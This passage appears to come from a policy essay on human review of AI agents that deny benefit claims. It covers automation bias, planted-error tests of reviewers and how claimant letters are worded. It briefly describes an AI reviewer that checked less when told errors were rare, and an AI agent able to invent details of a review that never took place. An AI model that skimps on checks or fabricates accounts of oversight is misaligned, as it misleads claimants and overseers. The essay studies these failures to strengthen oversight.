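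In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Lu says that workers who specialise in rescuing failed chats would need extra training, incentives and recognition. Dealing with angry people all day is hard on staff, and tired caseworkers may review claims poorly.

### Whether reviewers accept AI's mistakes

Review before a refusal is instead vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, because the reviewer sees a finished recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

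Experts in real institutions have sometimes resisted AI advice. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well and scored applicants from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw the score from one of the models, chosen at random.

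The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, or 73%. The admission rate for these applicants was about 4.4% when the higher score was shown and 4.0% when the lower one was. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1 points). The upper end would mean about a quarter more admissions, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that rejected applicants would care about. In about 70% of the disagreements, the two scores differed by only one or two steps.

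Results from American criminal courts are similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges working without it. They find no sign of over-reliance in the studies they review, and in Virginia the scores influenced sentences less over time.

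These results are only partly reassuring for the warehouse worker. Admissions officers and judges form their own view of a full case, with a score as one input, and the university did not automatically reject any applicant because of a score. A caseworker who confirms an agent's refusal starts with a decision, a summary that supports it and a letter ready to send. Disagreeing means more work for her, while an admissions officer has to read the application whatever the score.

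Some more direct evidence on catching errors conflicts. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare hotline in which staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when its displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. The hotline staff could draw on what callers told them, so one possible explanation for the conflict is that people catch errors when they have evidence the machine lacks.

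Overruling an algorithm can also do harm. Kentucky judges departed from a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An agency should therefore check whether its reviewers' reversals favour one group.

The design of the reviewer's screen may help reduce bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people decided whether to grant parole. They showed less bias by sex and ethnicity when the screen displayed the AI's possible ethnic bias alongside its advice than when they decided alone. However, the display was only marginally better than the same kind of AI advice without it, and the participants were not parole officers.

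More simply, an agency could hide the agent's recommendation from a random half of its reviewers until they have recorded their own view. If those reviewers catch more errors, the recommendation was swaying the others.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight can make things worse. People don't reliably correct algorithms, so the requirement gives little protection. But it reassures politicians and the public that even a flawed system is safe, which lets agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected and avoid responsibility for the harm.

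The objection applies even to a reviewer who does some good. Suppose that an agent wrongly refuses 100 people and its reviewer corrects 30 of those refusals, leaving 70. If caseworkers handling the same claims without AI would have wrongly refused only 50 people, the agency has made matters worse. Yet an evaluation that compared the agent with and without review would make the review look successful. To answer Green, an evaluation must compare the agent with review to the process it replaced.

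Professionals do sometimes correct algorithms. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%, according to a study that Lee and colleagues cite. Oversight can therefore work, but this example doesn't show that it works wherever a law requires it.

Another reply is to accept much of Green's argument and call for better oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it makes harms both less frequent and less severe, including harms caused by the human intervention itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer's job needs to be designed, as well as the software she uses.

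Green's objection is strong against a rule that only requires a clinician or caseworker to look at each denial. It is much weaker if the agency must show how many errors its reviewers catch and suspend the system if they catch too few. Agencies could still cheat by testing reviewers only on obvious errors, so someone outside the agency should choose the test cases.

### A test with planted errors

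To run such a test, researchers mix refusals that they know to be wrong into the reviewers' ordinary work. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI denials, of which 100 are wrong. She reverses 30 of the wrong ones and 18 of the 900 correct ones. Her overall reversal rate is

(30 + 18) / 1,000 = 4.8%

The 4.8% reversal rate doesn't show that the AI is accurate, though managers might read it that way. A person checked every denial, yet 70% of the errors survived. An inaccurate AI whose reviewers miss most of its errors can have the same reversal rate as a more accurate AI whose reviewers catch most of them.

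| | Wrong denials | Wrong denials reversed | Correct denials reversed | Reversal rate | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewer | 32 | 29 | 19 of 968 | 4.8% | 3 |
| The reviewer above | 100 | 30 | 18 of 900 | 4.8% | 70 |
| Reviewer who reverses files at random | 100 | 5 | 43 of 900 | 4.8% | 95 |

The reversal rate mixes three quantities:

reversal rate = e × C + (1 − e) × F

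Here e is the share of denials that are wrong, C is the share of wrong denials that the reviewer reverses, and F is the share of correct denials that she reverses. In the example, she reverses 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048, or 4.8%, of all denials. An agency that knows only this total has one equation with three unknowns. It can measure C and F with planted cases and then solve for e among its real denials, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

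The agency can also use the two rates to decide what to fix. This reviewer's sensitivity (d') is about 1.5, so she can partly distinguish wrong denials from correct ones, but she leans heavily towards upholding them. If the agency only urged her to be more suspicious until she leaned neither way, she would reverse about 78 of the wrong denials and 200 of the correct ones. More time or better evidence could help her reverse more wrong denials without reversing so many correct ones. The agency can test the effect of more time by giving a random half of its reviewers twice as long.

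The planted errors should resemble the agent's own. Researchers can look for them among closed claims that the agent refused, choosing those where two experienced caseworkers independently reviewed the original evidence and agreed that the claimant qualified. They also need correct refusals to measure F. The agency should not send letters on planted cases, and it should tell reviewers that tests happen without saying which files are tests.

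Missing evidence should be its own category of planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Human caseworkers may do better, but a missing surgeon's report is the same kind of error. Researchers should plant some omissions that reviewers can find only by checking the original file, such as a report that the agent's summary leaves out. A reviewer who catches mistakes in the summary but none of these omissions is probably not opening the file.

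The share of planted errors can change how carefully people look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer that checked financial drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told it that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. The researchers caution that the test is not direct evidence about people. Still, caseworkers who expect the agent to be right may also check less, and those who know a test is under way may check more than usual.

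Keeping planted errors rare and running the test for longer is therefore safer. If 2% of the cases reviewed contain a planted error, reviewers must go through 5,000 cases to see 100 of them. If they catch 30 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 22% to 40%. That is precise enough to show that the review is failing, but not to rank individual caseworkers, who would each see only a few planted errors.

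### How human involvement affects perceived fairness

Claimants can't see catch rates, so their opinion of a review depends mostly on what the agency tells them about it. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge different combinations of humans and AI. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to tourists, then ran a vignette experiment with 223 others about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals.

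Some participants read that AI decided whether to send the owner a warning. Others read that AI screened the property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided. Participants thought the civil servant and AI together were more able and more benevolent than AI alone. On a scale from −3 to 3, benevolence averaged −0.49 with the civil servant and −1.68 without, so people saw even the combination as slightly uncaring.

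People who rated the decision-maker higher for ability and integrity also rated the process as fairer, while benevolence ratings made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the other two. The researchers think the civil servant improved perceived fairness by making the process seem more competent and honest. This explanation is less certain than the effect on ability ratings, because the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone who likes a process may rate everything about it highly.

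The civil servant in this study made the decision, whereas the supervisor in the earlier loan experiment did not, and including that supervisor did not increase perceived fairness. This difference gives agencies a reason to describe supervisors as decision-makers. Participants saw only a description, so they would have given the same ratings to a civil servant who approved every case without reading it.

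### Whether claimants can recognise a real review

A researcher can test whether people can tell three kinds of review apart, using cases from the agency's logs. In a real review, a caseworker with authority to reverse the decision opens the original evidence and gives her reasons. In a nominal review, a caseworker confirms the refusal without opening the file. In an automated review, software checks the claim again and nobody looks at it. All the cases should have the same outcome, so that people can't use it to guess the kind of review.

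Past claimants would read the letters from these reviews. After the usual open questions, the researcher would ask whether a person read the file, whether that person could have changed the decision, and what role software played. Randomly assigning live appeals to a nominal review would be wrong, so the study has to use closed cases or existing differences between offices.

If every letter says only that "a member of staff has reviewed your claim", people will probably do no better than chance at telling a nominal review from a real one. Adding detail may not help by itself. For example, an AI agent can easily write that a hypothetical caseworker named Helen spent half an hour on the surgeon's report, and people may believe it even if no such review took place.

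| Letter | Say a person read the file, after a real review | Say so after a nominal review | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence | 60% | 58% | 0.05 |
| Detailed letter, with wording that staff or software choose freely | 85% | 83% | 0.08 |
| Detailed letter, with facts taken from the log | 85% | 20% | 1.88 |

The freely worded letter makes many more people believe that someone read their file, but it raises that belief almost equally whether or not anyone did. A satisfaction survey would still show the letter as an improvement. Claimants can tell the reviews apart only when the letter has to match the log, so outside auditors should regularly compare the two.

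After a real review, the warehouse worker's letter could read: "Helen Marsh reviewed your claim on 2 April. She took no part in the first decision and had the authority to change it. Our software had marked your claim for refusal. She read your hospital records and listened to your phone interview. We have no report from a surgeon. If you have seen a surgeon, send us the report or the clinic's name by 2 May, and Helen Marsh will look at your claim again. You can reach her on this number."

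Her reasons for upholding the refusal would come next, followed by a note on whether software drafted the letter. If staff have good reason to fear harassment, a reference number traceable to the same reviewer could replace her name. The sentence about the surgeon may help the worker most, because it shows him a gap that neither the agent nor Helen Marsh could see.

After an automated review, the letter should be just as plain: "Our software checked your claim again and did not change the decision. No member of staff has read your file. To ask a caseworker to read it, phone this number by 2 May."
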